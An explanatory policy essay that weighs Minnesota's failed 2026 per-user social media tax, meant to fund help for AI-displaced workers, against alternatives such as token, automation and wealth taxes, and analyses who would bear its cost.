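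## Should social media companies pay for job losses caused by AI?

Taxing social media companies is a reasonable way to raise money from very profitable firms, but it does a poor job of charging whoever is responsible for AI job losses. Several of the companies that would pay the most under Walz's tax do develop AI. But Anthropic, which sells AI mostly to businesses, would pay nothing, and neither would an employer that replaced its whole accounts department with software.

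Walz never explained why social media companies in particular should pay. Someone defending the choice could make four claims:

1. The companies that own the largest platforms also build AI.
2. They trained that AI partly on what their users posted.
3. They can easily afford the tax.
4. A state can count a platform's users more easily than it can measure how much AI its employers use.

### Which platform owners build AI

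The Department of Revenue didn't name the 14 platforms it expected to pay the tax. The table covers the companies that own most of the obvious candidates, plus two AI developers for comparison.

| Company | Main social platforms | Develops leading general-purpose AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Yes |
| Google | YouTube | Yes |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn | Yes |
| SpaceX, through xAI | X | Yes |
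| Snap | Snapchat | No |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | No |
| Reddit | Reddit | No |
| OpenAI | None since it decided to close Sora | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | Yes |

Meta and Google would probably pay about half the tax between them. If Facebook, Instagram and YouTube each had 200 million US users, the two companies would owe $49 million of the roughly $97 million annual total under the department's method. LinkedIn and X would raise the AI developers' share. TikTok is harder to classify, because ByteDance develops AI but has held only a minority stake in the US app's operator since January 2026.

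Snap, Pinterest and Reddit all use AI, and Pinterest trains some of its own models to recommend pictures. None of them sells a general-purpose model that an insurer could use to replace its claims clerks, but they would pay the same rates as Meta.

The companies the tax leaves out are a bigger problem. OpenAI came closest to qualifying with Sora, an app it launched in September 2025, where people made short AI videos, posted them to a common feed and followed one another. That fits the bill's definition of a social media platform fairly well, although OpenAI could have argued that its model, not the account holders, created the videos. But in March 2026, months before the tax would have started, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. ChatGPT has group chats, but like other chatbots it would probably fall outside the definition.

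Anthropic has no product that comes close to meeting the definition of a social media platform. But the Stanford payroll study linked automation to slower job growth for young workers using data on how people use Anthropic's model, Claude.

### What users' posts contributed

The claim about training data is true of the biggest companies. Meta trains models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Google has used YouTube videos. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for access to its users' posts.

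The connection between training AI on users' posts and job losses is indirect, though. Developers also trained their models on books, news articles, Wikipedia and public code, and a model that does bookkeeping probably learned more from code and business documents than from users' personal photos. A platform would also owe the same tax regardless of how many models, if any, it trained on its users' posts.

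If AI companies owe people for using their posts to build AI, the tax also charges some of the wrong companies. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had taken Reddit posts for training without permission. Anthropic disputes this. Whatever the outcome of the case, Reddit would pay Walz's tax for holding its users' data and Anthropic would pay nothing.

### Whether they can afford it

Meta could easily afford the tax. It made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, so paying the entire $97 million itself would have taken less than 0.2% of that. Tax breaks also reduce these companies' federal taxes. They saved Alphabet, Google's parent, $18.4 billion in 2025 and Meta $13.7 billion, according to Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy figures cited in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Meta's effective federal rate was 3.6%, compared with the standard rate of 21%.

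A better argument for the tax than who builds AI is that social media companies can afford to pay it. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. It might be years before a state could tax AI developers' profits, while Meta and Google have the money now.

The argument doesn't apply to every platform. Snap lost almost $700 million in 2024 but would still owe the tax. OpenAI and Anthropic also lose money, but both have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, and a tax on their sales could collect money long before they made a profit.

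### Whether users are easier to count

Duplicate accounts, travelers and dormant profiles make it hard to count Minnesota's social media users, and AI use can be even harder to measure. An insurer in St. Paul might buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service, run it on servers in Virginia and use the results in offices in six states. It could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, in which case there would be no seller to file a tax return.

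But a state can tax most uses of AI without measuring all of them. Several states already charge sales tax on software used over the internet, and sellers assign each sale to a state using the customer's address. Minnesota could do the same for AI subscriptions. The tax would miss open models, and large companies would argue about how many of their users were in Minnesota, but a tax on social media platforms would raise similar disputes about which TikTok users count as Minnesotans.

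### Cause, gain and ability to pay

The four claims draw on different ideas about who should pay for a harm. One is that whoever caused it should pay, as with pollution. Another is that whoever gained should compensate whoever lost, even if the gainer did nothing wrong. A third is that whoever can most easily bear the cost should pay, whatever their part in the harm.

Walz's tax is poorly targeted at the companies that cause AI job losses. When an insurer replaces clerks with AI, the insurer made the decision and a developer supplied the tool. Meta would be taxed even though it may have had no part in either. If the insurer used Google's model, Google would be taxed, but only because it owns YouTube, and it would owe the same amount if it stopped selling AI to businesses.

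The case for taxing the platforms is a little stronger if the companies that gain from AI should pay. Platforms have probably made a lot of money by using AI to choose what people see and to target ads. But when AI replaces a clerk, the gains go first to her employer, then perhaps to its customers through lower prices, and to the company that sold the software.

The strongest argument for the tax is that the companies can afford it. Zack Stephenson, the DFL leader in the House, argued roughly this when he called for shifting the burden onto "the most profitable, largest companies that have ever existed", according to FOX 9's *What failed at Minnesota Capitol*. Ability to pay is a reasonable basis for a tax, but it doesn't explain why this one should apply only to social media, since Nvidia, which sells most of the chips behind the AI boom, would pay nothing.

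A defender could reply that governments pay for many programs with unrelated taxes, and that a laid-off bookkeeper cares more about getting help than about who paid for it. This seems right, but it means the link to AI is no reason to tax social media companies in particular. Supporters would have to justify the tax by making the case for taxing data, or by pointing to the profits of large companies.

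Because the tax isn't tied to job losses, it also gives firms no reason to displace fewer workers. An employer that lays off 50 people owes nothing extra, and neither does the developer whose software replaced them. Meta could cut its tax by having fewer Minnesota users, but not by retraining staff or designing AI that helps people do their jobs. This is a flaw only if the state should be trying to slow displacement. If AI makes the economy richer overall, a tax that doesn't discourage its use and funds help for the people who lose out may be better than one that does discourage it.

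### Taxing the use of AI

The most direct alternative is to tax AI itself. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has called for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants a token tax on commercial AI use to pay for apprenticeships, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. In August 2026, Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies to fund a new agency that creates jobs, according to MLex's *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026).

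A fixed tax per token would raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage than the price of expensive ones. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 5% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens and 50% to one that costs $1, although the expensive model is probably the one that can replace an analyst. As prices fell, the tax would weigh more heavily on the cheapest uses. Developers could also reduce the tax by redesigning their models to split the same text into fewer tokens.

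A state could tax a percentage of AI companies' sales, which would raise money even from companies that make no profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue from each use of a model. He called this a "token tax", but it would work more like a sales tax, and Anthropic would have to pay it.

Either version would still tax good and bad uses alike. A hospital using AI to help nurses write up notes would pay the same rate as an insurer using it to replace clerks. Going by the payroll study, much of the tax would be on uses with no clear effect on young workers' jobs.

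Taxing computing power has the same problem, and the computing may not happen in the state where the jobs are lost. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports that Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for electricity used by qualifying data centers in July 2025. But the servers that do a Minnesota clerk's work could be in Iowa, and servers in Minnesota may serve customers in Texas. A high tax on data centers would mostly encourage companies to build them in another state.

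AI developers have put forward some of these ideas themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) included taxes on computing or tokens among the options to explore if AI caused moderate disruption, and public investment funds with stakes in AI companies if it caused much more. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and looking into taxes on automated labor. Neither paper gave a rate or a start date for these taxes, and neither company has promised to back any particular bill. Still, the companies were discussing taxes they would have to pay themselves, unlike Walz's tax on social media platforms.

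### Taxing automation

Employers decide whether to replace people with AI, so a tax on them would most closely match the cause of the job losses. Voters seem to like the idea. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll by Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to pay for help for workers. That description fits the insurer in the example above but not Pinterest.

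Economists have mostly been wary of taxing machines. If a machine does a job more cheaply than a person, a tax that keeps the person doing it leaves less for everyone to share. It's usually better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can and then tax incomes to help the people who lose out.

The case for an exception starts with the fact that an income tax treats people with the same income alike. If a government wants to help clerks whose wages are falling because of AI, it can't use an income tax to help a clerk who earns $50,000 without also helping an electrician who earns $50,000. A tax on the software that replaces clerks would mainly help clerks, because it raises demand for their work and has little effect on electricians. A small tax of this kind does little economic harm, since it stops only the purchases that would barely have saved employers money. A higher tax also stops purchases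 that would have saved them a lot.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate that the best tax on industrial robots in the United States is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. A tax meant to stop companies from automating would be much higher. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. Their estimate is for factory robots and should not be applied directly to AI, but the reasoning suggests starting with a low rate.

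João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a related conclusion in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, people choose an occupation when they are young and can't change it later. Under these assumptions, the government should tax robots while workers who chose routine jobs before automation are still working. It should stop once they have retired, because new workers can anticipate automation and choose other occupations.

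This argument applies much better to a 55-year-old claims adjuster than to the people in their early twenties whom firms aren't hiring. They can still change careers, although that may not reassure a computer science graduate with student loans.

A state would also have trouble running such a tax. It would have to decide whether to count a spreadsheet that saves a worker a few hours as automation, or only tools like a chatbot that replaces a call center. An insurer with offices in Minnesota and Wisconsin could avoid Minnesota's tax by automating its Wisconsin jobs first, or by moving its Minnesota jobs to Wisconsin before automating them.

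A tax on layoffs would be simpler, because the state already knows when a former employee claims unemployment benefits. A US employer's unemployment insurance tax generally rises when more of its former workers claim, so Minnesota could add a surcharge without building a new system. But an employer that expects to be taxed for laying someone off has a reason not to hire that person. Since AI's clearest effect so far is on hiring, a layoff tax could make the main problem worse.

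### A 90-day notice requirement

A 2026 Minnesota bill, HF 4369, would have put the duty directly on employers. Sponsored by David Gottfried, a DFL representative from Shoreview, it would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before deploying technology that could displace jobs, keep employees on their regular pay during that time, and offer them training. Gottfried introduced it the same week Walz announced his tax proposal.

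The bill covered employers with at least 50 full-time equivalent employees in the state, according to HR News Canada's *Minnesota bill would give AI-displaced workers 90 days notice, paid retraining*. They would have had to notify workers' unions or other representatives, the state labor department, local officials and the regional workforce board. An employer that broke the rules could have lost eligibility for state contracts and had to pay up to $10,000 per employee.

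That maximum fine may be too low, because 90 days' pay exceeds $10,000 for anyone who earns more than about $40,600 a year. An employer with no state contracts and no work for its staff might save money by ignoring the law, unless it also had to pay the missing wages.

Deciding when the duty applies is harder. The Senate version, *S.F. No. 4576* (Maye Quade and McEwen, 2026), defined technological displacement as the elimination of positions, or a cut in hours equal to at least 10% of a unit's or department's working time within 12 months. In a team of 20 clerks, that is two full-time jobs' worth of hours. The House bill had set the threshold at 25%, or five jobs' worth. The Senate bill also required AI or other automation to be the cause "in whole or in substantial part". An employer could describe the same change as a reorganization, and the state would then have to guess at the employer's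 motives, as federal investigators had to with layoffs caused by trade.

HF 4369 would have raised no money except from fines, and it would have done nothing for graduates whom nobody hired. Its main advantage over the tax was that the state would have learned from the notices which employers were replacing people, in which jobs and where. The AI readiness council would have needed that information to spend its money well, so the two proposals would have worked better together than either alone.

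Legislators were friendlier to the bill than to most tax proposals. Isaac Schultz, a Republican, agreed to work with Gottfried on it but urged a "measure twice, cut once" approach. Emma Greenman, a DFL member, answered that technology companies wouldn't wait. Gottfried presented the bill for information only, and the House committee took no vote. The Senate's labor committee approved an amended version, which went to another committee on 7 April and advanced no further, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026).

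Other states have considered similar rules. New Jersey's bill would require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off more than 25 people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 each, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

### Minnesota's other technology tax

News reports at the end of the 2026 session seemed to refer to a second tax on technology. Bloomberg Tax listed "new taxes on technology and social media companies" among the ideas that legislators dropped, and FOX 9 referred to proposed taxes on social media and "artificial intelligence companies". FOX 9 didn't name a bill and may have meant Walz's tax, which included an AI fund.

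The bill that best fits Bloomberg Tax's description is HF 4343, by DFL Representative Liz Lee. It would have extended the sales tax to digital and nondigital advertising services and used some of the money to cut the general rate from 6.5% to 6.375%. The change would have applied to sales after 30 September 2026. We Make Minnesota, the coalition that had supported the 2025 social media tax, wrote in a letter in the Minnesota House committee's records that five technology companies control more than two-thirds of US advertising revenue.

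The sales tax on ads would have been an even less precise way to make AI companies pay than Walz's tax. It covered billboards and ad design as well as search engine marketing, according to NFIB's *Minnesota Legislature Debates New Taxes* (2026). NFIB, a lobbying group for small businesses, opposed it because its members buy those services. A sales tax on ads appears on the advertiser's invoice, so a hardware store in Bemidji would see the charge directly.

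HF 4343 does have one advantage over a head count, since the revenue would rise with what platforms earn from advertising.

### Taxing capital

If AI moves income from employees to company owners, a state could tax the owners. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so a large shift would leave governments with less revenue just as more people needed help.

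Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood start from the same worry in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a 2026 working paper. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the paper. The two economists would avoid taxing the normal return on capital, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, because taxing it discourages investment. They would instead tax rents, the extra profit from owning something others can't reproduce. Their examples include unimproved land, radio spectrum and "unique datasets", according to the summary *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

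That last example is probably the best support in economic theory for charging Meta. Nobody else can recreate 20 years of Facebook users' posts and friendships, so Meta can earn more from them than it needs to keep the site running. But Walz's tax, which depends only on the number of users, wouldn't measure that extra profit.

Minnesota legislators also discussed a broader tax on capital, HF 4616, which proposed an annual 1% tax on wealth above $10 million. DFL Representative Michael Howard defended it as a response to inequality, while opponents said rich people would leave the state. NFIB added that a business owner's wealth may consist of buildings and equipment, which the owner can't easily use to pay a tax bill. The risk of people moving away is smaller for a federal tax. Zaretsky reports in *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a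 federal tax that would give the US government a 50% stake in large AI companies.

A wealth tax would follow ability to pay more closely than a tax on users. But valuing private companies, farms and paintings every year would be much harder for the state than counting Instagram accounts.

### Paying from general revenue

The simplest option would have been to fund the AI programs from taxes that Minnesota already collects. Employers and shareholders who gain from AI would contribute along with other taxpayers, and the state wouldn't have to decide who was to blame for job losses. Legislators would also have to weigh retraining against schools and nursing homes in each budget, which supporters of retraining might see as a weakness.

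This option looked expensive in March 2026, when the forecast left little to spare for FY 2028-29, but it looks much more affordable now. Marsden reported that Minnesota's November forecast projected a $5.7 billion balance for those two years. Officials credited the better economic outlook largely to AI-related business investment, with corporate profits and capital gains bringing in more tax. The state had therefore started collecting money from the AI boom through ordinary taxes. Walz's program would have cost about $194 million over the same two years, or 3.4% of the projected balance.

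However, about $5 billion of that balance is carried over from the current budget, and the state expects spending to exceed revenue by $1.8 billion in FY 2030-31. Revenue from taxes on profits and capital gains also falls quickly when share prices do. If the AI boom ended in a crash, Minnesota could lose that revenue in the same year it had the most laid-off workers to retrain. People would probably keep using Instagram, so revenue from a per-user tax would be steadier.

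## Who would bear the cost of the tax?

The platforms would pay the tax, but they could try to recover the money from advertisers or users. Economic theory suggests that the owners of the largest platforms would bear most of a per-user tax, because selling more ads would not increase the tax a platform owed. This is less certain because Amazon, Google and Meta have all added the cost of European digital taxes to their customers' bills. Even if Meta did the same in Minnesota, its ads would cost only about 4% more. The tax would take a much larger share of revenue from platforms that earn little from each user.

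### Taxing a product that has no price

If Minnesota put a 50-cent tax on every pizza, a pizzeria might raise its price by 30 cents and absorb the other 20. The split would depend mostly on how easily its customers could eat something else. Facebook can't raise its price for users this way because it charges them nothing. It makes its money by selling ads.

Suppose a platform earns $100 a year by showing ads to a woman in Rochester, and a $6 tax on her account leaves it with $94. The platform has presumably already chosen the ad prices that bring in the most money. Raising them would reduce its revenue, and it would still owe the $6. Its best choice is to leave prices alone, so its shareholders, most of whom live outside Minnesota, lose $6.

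A tax on advertising revenue can have the same result. If showing an ad costs a platform almost nothing, the prices that bring in the most revenue are still the most profitable when the platform keeps only 90 cents of every ad dollar. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* raises this possibility for digital services taxes, which several countries charge on large technology companies' local revenue.

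This reasoning assumes that the platform's audience is fixed. Bourreau, Caillaud and De Nijs (2017), in *Taxation of a Digital Monopoly Platform*, modeled a free platform whose users decide how much data to share and get some benefit from relevant ads. If the government taxes the data, the platform has a reason to collect less of it. It can do this by raising ad prices, because fewer businesses then advertise, so users find the ads less useful and share less data. Advertisers therefore bear part of the tax.

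A simpler example in the same paper is closer to Walz's tax, which wouldn't depend on how much data each user shares. In that example, people either share all their data or don't use the platform, so a tax on data is the same as a tax on users. The platform charges for both subscriptions and ads. When taxed, it raises the subscription fee by half the tax, or $3 for a $6 tax, and leaves its ad prices unchanged. To pass on the tax this way, Facebook would first have to start charging a subscription fee.

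Bourreau and colleagues also warned that a data tax could cost a government more in lost sales taxes than it raised, because fewer ads lead to fewer purchases. In their simple example, this happens only when the sales tax rate is above 100%, so it isn't much of a worry for Minnesota, whose general rate is below 7%.

### What $6 means to different platforms

Minnesota's top rate of 50 cents a month comes to $6 a year. The table compares that with what four companies reported earning per user. The Meta figure is for 2023, the last year it published one, and the others are for 2024. The last column shows a 10% tax on advertising revenue, assuming all of each company's revenue comes from advertising.

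| Company and type of user | Revenue per user per year | $6 as a share of revenue | 10% advertising tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, monthly Facebook users in the US and Canada | $227 | 2.6% | $22.70 |
| Snap, daily users in North America | $33 | 18% | $3.30 |
| Pinterest, monthly users in the US and Canada | $29 | 21% | $2.90 |
| Reddit, daily US visitors | $23 | 26% | $2.30 |

The 10% rate comes from Illinois, which plans to charge both kinds of tax from January 2027, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026). A platform that earned $60 a year from each user would owe the same under either tax. Meta earns far more than that per user and would owe less under the per-user tax, while the other three would owe less under the advertising tax.

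The companies count users differently, so the comparison is rough. Meta's $227 includes revenue from Instagram, and Meta would owe up to $12 in tax for someone with accounts on both Facebook and Instagram. Snap's figure is for daily users, but the tax would also cover people who open the app once a month. Worldwide, Snapchat has about two monthly users for every daily one, so the top rate would come to about $12 for each daily user. Reddit's figure includes logged-out visitors, who wouldn't count toward the tax.

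The lower bands would keep each platform's average tax per user below $6. If Pinterest had 1.5 million users in Minnesota, it would owe about $5 million a year, or $3.32 per user, which is 11% of its revenue per user. If Facebook and Instagram had 3.4 million each, Meta would owe about $33 million, or 4% of its revenue from those users. Revenue per user has generally risen since these figures were published, so the tax would take a somewhat smaller share by 2027.

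The lower rates protect small platforms. The heaviest burden would fall on mid-sized platforms, which are large enough to reach the top rate but earn much less per user than Meta. If the tax led these platforms to spend less on attracting Minnesotans, Meta would probably gain some of their business.

Wethekam and Nicely, writing for the business group COST in 2025, objected that the tax treats all data collection as equally valuable. They raised this as a constitutional problem, but it is also the main economic weakness of a per-user tax.

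### What companies did after similar taxes

*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements, using the fees Amazon charges other sellers for storing, packing and delivering their goods. France, Italy and Spain had introduced digital services taxes of 3%, and the United Kingdom one of 2%. Germany had none, so it could serve as a comparison. Amazon raised its fees by about the full amount of the tax in France and Spain, by more than that in the UK, and by little in Italy.

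In that draft, the average increase was about half the tax. In a later version, Langenmayr and Muddasani concluded that fees rose by roughly the whole tax in most of the countries. Sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. Their prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6%, depending on the country, relative to the prices of identical goods that Amazon sold itself, which the tax didn't cover.

Amazon doesn't seem to have recovered the money through its Prime subscriptions. It changed the price of Prime only once in the period, in August 2022, in all five countries at once, including Germany.

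These results don't carry over well to Walz's tax. Amazon owed more tax with every sale, and delivering a parcel costs money, so even the theory predicts higher fees. A social media platform would owe the same amount in Minnesota however many ads it showed each user.

Online advertising is a closer comparison. Google has added 5% to invoices for ads shown in Austria since July 2023, and it dropped a 2.5% Canadian fee after Canada repealed its digital tax, according to Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*. Meta absorbed such taxes for years, but in March 2026 it announced that from 1 July it would charge advertisers 2% in the UK, 3% in France, Italy and Spain, and 5% in Austria and Turkey, according to Reuters' *Meta to charge advertisers a fee to offset Europe's digital taxes* (2026). Meta gave the example that $100 of ads shown in Italy would cost $103 before sales tax,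 according to Search Engine Land's *Meta is passing Europe’s digital taxes directly to advertisers*.

Platforms may still bear the tax even if they add it to advertisers' invoices as a surcharge, because they sell most of their ads by auction. Suppose a café in Duluth will pay up to $10 to show an ad a thousand times, and the platform adds a 4% fee. The café can lower its top bid to about $9.62, which comes to $10 with the fee. If every advertiser does this and the platform has the same amount of ad space to sell, auction prices fall by enough to cancel the fee, so the café pays the same total as before and the platform bears the tax.

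Advertisers would pay more if platforms sold less ad space. Lassmann and colleagues (2025), in *Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market*, found that the corporate tax rates Facebook faced had a sizable effect on its ad prices. Their explanation is that users will tolerate only so many ads, so Facebook sells less space to advertisers in countries where it pays more tax. Minnesota's tax would give Facebook no reason to sell less space to Minnesota advertisers, because it would owe the same for a user in St. Cloud whether a local bakery or a California carmaker bought the ad.

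The Tax Foundation, a think tank, cites a much starker estimate for France, in which consumers would bear 55% of the digital services tax, online vendors 40% and digital companies 5%. This was a forecast, and the French tax applied to marketplaces as well as advertising.

The closest test is Chicago, which has charged platforms 50 cents a month per user since January 2026. X, Facebook and TikTok began paying in February, according to WTTW News' *Lawsuit Aims to Block Chicago's Tax on Social Media Companies*. NetChoice, the trade association suing the city, predicted that the cost of advertising there would "dramatically increase". But a month after the first payment, Meta announced new fees for six countries and did not list Chicago or any other American city.

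That is only weak evidence that Meta will keep absorbing the Chicago tax. NetChoice said in its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it believed its members had paid the first month under protest. A company that hopes for a refund from the city has a reason not to bill advertisers yet, since they might want refunds too. Meta also waited about six years before adding a fee for the UK's tax.

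### The cost to small businesses

In April 2026, the small business group NFIB objected that the tax would raise advertising costs for small businesses that rely on social media for affordable marketing. It also said that platforms might limit their features or offer fewer advertising services in Minnesota, which would leave those businesses with fewer ways to reach customers.

Forsberg (2025), a Twin Cities restaurant owner, made the first objection more personally in *Taxing social media in Minnesota would hurt small businesses like mine*, writing that Meta and X would be "forwarding my money" to the state. He pointed out that a $50 campaign can fill tables on a slow Tuesday, and that a $7 million Super Bowl commercial would go untaxed. Meeks (2026), in *Why Walz’s proposed social media tax is a bad idea*, argued that companies rarely absorb taxes on advertising. Meeks correctly described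 Walz's proposal as a per-user tax, but in this argument treated it as a tax on ads, as Forsberg did with the 2025 version.

If Meta did recover its whole $33 million from ads shown to Minnesotans, Forsberg's $50 campaign would cost about $2 more, and a shop that spends $500 a month would pay roughly $250 more a year. On Pinterest, the $50 campaign would cost almost $6 more. Those increases would matter to a restaurant with thin margins, but local businesses would pay only part of the total, because national chains also advertise to Minnesotans.

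Supporters could reply that global platforms set their prices nationally. If Meta spread the $33 million over all its US and Canadian revenue, Forsberg would pay about 5 cents more for every $100 of ads. But auction prices already vary with the audience, and Meta could add a fee for ads seen in Minnesota, since its European fees already depend on where people see the ad. Adding the fee may not be worth the trouble for one state, but it would be if several states adopted similar taxes.

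NFIB is right that platforms could charge advertisers for the tax, and the European surcharges show that they're willing to. The evidence that advertisers would pay more in total is weaker. The owners of Meta and Google would probably bear most of the cost of a per-user tax at first, but advertisers' share could grow if platforms added a local fee and sold less ad space. Nobody has measured who bears the cost of a tax like this one.

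### Fees, more ads and fewer features

The tax would be unlikely to make Meta start charging Minnesotans. If Meta introduced a fee of $6 a year, it would lose $227 in revenue for each person who left, so without the tax, it would gain from the fee only if fewer than 2.57% of users left. The tax would raise that threshold only slightly, to 2.64%. For Pinterest, the threshold would rise from 17% to 21%, so a platform like that would have more reason to consider a fee. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker's original proposal would have barred platforms from passing the cost on to users.

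The tax could also affect users by leading platforms to show more ads. Platforms limit ads partly because too many would drive users away. If a platform owes $6 a year in tax for each user, it loses slightly less money when one leaves, so it might risk showing a few more ads. It would then have more ad space to sell, which should make ads slightly cheaper, the opposite of what NFIB expects.

NFIB's fear that platforms would offer fewer features is harder to justify. Dropping a feature would not lower a platform's tax unless people closed their accounts, and offering fewer advertising services would reduce its revenue but not its tax. Leaving Minnesota would make sense only if a platform's profit there, before the tax, were smaller than the tax. That is very unlikely for Meta but possible for a platform that barely makes money.

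### Deleting accounts and staying small

If the tax covered dormant accounts, a platform would save money by deleting any account it expected to bring in less than the tax. For a platform with well over a million Minnesota users, each deletion would save $6 a year, so deleting 100,000 abandoned accounts would save $600,000. In the lower bands, each deletion would save $3 or $1.20 a year.

Whether a platform should delete an idle account would depend on how likely its owner was to return. If a returning user brings in $227 a year, Facebook should keep any account with more than about a 2.6% chance of being used again within the year. For Pinterest, the threshold would be about 21%, so it would have reason to delete many more accounts. It would have to erase the data too, which would be good for privacy, but users who came back would lose what they had saved. If the state taxed only accounts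 used that month, platforms could keep idle accounts without paying tax on them.

The 100,000-user threshold is the only one a platform might gain by staying below, because passing it would mean filing monthly returns and working out where its users live. Suppose that work costs $50,000 a year, and each extra user brings in $5 of profit before tax. The tax would take $1.20 of that, so the platform would need about 13,000 more users to cover the $50,000. A platform that expected to stop growing at 105,000 users would be better off at 100,000, but it would have to turn Minnesotans away to stay there.

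Chicago's revenue so far doesn't suggest that platforms are deleting accounts on a large scale. The city expects to collect $48.6 million in 2026, nearly 57% more than it first forecast, according to a December 2026 WTTW News report on the mayor's proposed budget. At 50 cents per account per month, that is about 8 million taxed accounts, or three for every resident. The original forecast may have been too low, and platforms may have deleted some accounts anyway. But the city expects slightly more revenue in 2027, $49.2 million, so it isn't planning for platforms to reduce their user counts.

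## What happened to the proposal, and who has enacted such a tax?

On 17 May 2026 the Minnesota Legislature passed a tax bill that left out Walz's social media tax. Chicago had been charging platforms per user since January, and in June Illinois enacted a fee that starts on 1 January 2027 and has the same brackets as Minnesota's social media tax bill. Minnesota's Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party won the governor's office and both chambers in November, and its legislative leaders still want a social media tax. But the incoming governor, Amy Klobuchar, has promised not to raise taxes.

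### From April to the last weekend

The Senate Taxes Committee took up the governor's bill, SF 5052, on 14 April. The bill's sponsor, Ann Rest, had written the 2025 version of the tax. In the House, Aisha Gomez and Greg Davids, the DFL and Republican co-chairs of the Taxes Committee, introduced HF 5055 on 22 April. Davids's party had ruled out any tax increase that year, so he probably put his name on the bill because he was a co-chair. The committee held a hearing the next day, but the bill had formally gone to the rules committee. Its official history, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5055* (2026), lists no later action.

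Walz's fellow Democrats in the Senate turned SF 5052 into their main tax bill. By 28 April, they had kept a social media tax but raised its rates to between 50 and 90 cents. They had also dropped his AI programs and sent the money to the general fund, where it would mostly have paid for property tax refunds. The tax failed almost three weeks later.

The House produced no tax bill. Normally each chamber writes one and negotiators settle the differences. This time, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Omnibus tax bill headed to governor's desk* (2026), the two tax committees met twice as a "discussion group" and then continued in private. Paul Marquart, the revenue commissioner, who had presented Walz's tax to legislators in the spring, was the moderator.

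Walz and legislative leaders announced the outline of a budget deal on 13 May, and the tax negotiators reached an agreement on the evening of 17 May. They replaced the text of HF 2438, a 2025 transportation bill, with that agreement. The House passed the bill 126 to 8 and the Senate passed it 52 to 15.

### Why a tie was enough to stop it

*Not with a bang but a fizzle* (Minnesota Budget Project, 2026) notes that the DFL had 101 legislators across both chambers and the Republicans had 100. The House was tied, so either party could block a bill there by staying united. Republicans could therefore stop the tax without persuading any DFL members to oppose it.

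When the session ended, Republican Speaker Lisa Demuth said of the result, "Were all of these things we would have done as a caucus? No," but she thought the two years of shared work had been good for the state. The Minnesota Legislature's *Evenly-split House compromises to pass major legislation* (2026), which quotes her, lists gun restrictions and aid for businesses hurt by immigration enforcement as disappointments for House DFL leaders. It does not list the social media tax, which is weak evidence that the tax wasn't one of the party's priorities in the final talks.

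The public arguments had changed little since 2025. Zack Stephenson, the House DFL leader, wanted very profitable companies to carry more of the tax burden, and the small business group NFIB warned that the tax would raise advertising prices for its members. Neither argument affected the outcome much, because Republicans had ruled out tax increases before Walz announced his proposal.

Republicans would accept new rules for social media companies but not a new tax on them. The same Legislature passed age verification rules for platforms, with parental approval and special treatment of accounts for children under 16. Those rules may be expensive for platforms to follow. The outcome was similar in 2025, when warning labels passed and the tax failed.

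Republicans did accept some measures that raised revenue. The Minnesota Budget Project calculated that the final tax bill would add a net $342 million to the general fund in FY 2028-29, more than the $238 million it had expected from Walz's tax package. Minnesota has to decide which federal tax changes to adopt in its own law, and the choices legislators made in 2026 raised more than they cost over that period. Such choices are easier for legislators to defend than a new tax, even if some taxpayers end up paying more.

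The final bill still increased homeowners' refunds by 14.88% for one year, more than the Senate had planned, at a cost of $125 million from the general fund. The Minnesota Budget Project complained that renters, who pay property tax through their rent, got nothing. It also calculated that the session's decisions would leave less than $5 million at the end of FY 2028-29, down from the $377 million in the February forecast.

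The AI readiness account was left without its source of money. HF 5055 and SF 5052 expired with the 2025-26 Legislature, so reviving the tax will require a new bill.

### Chicago's flat rate

Chicago charges platforms with more than 100,000 users in the city 50 cents a month per user. Its tax has no lower brackets, so a platform with 1 million local users pays around three times the $165,000 a month it would owe under Minnesota's brackets. The difference is smaller for the largest platforms, since most of their users would be in Minnesota's 50-cent bracket.

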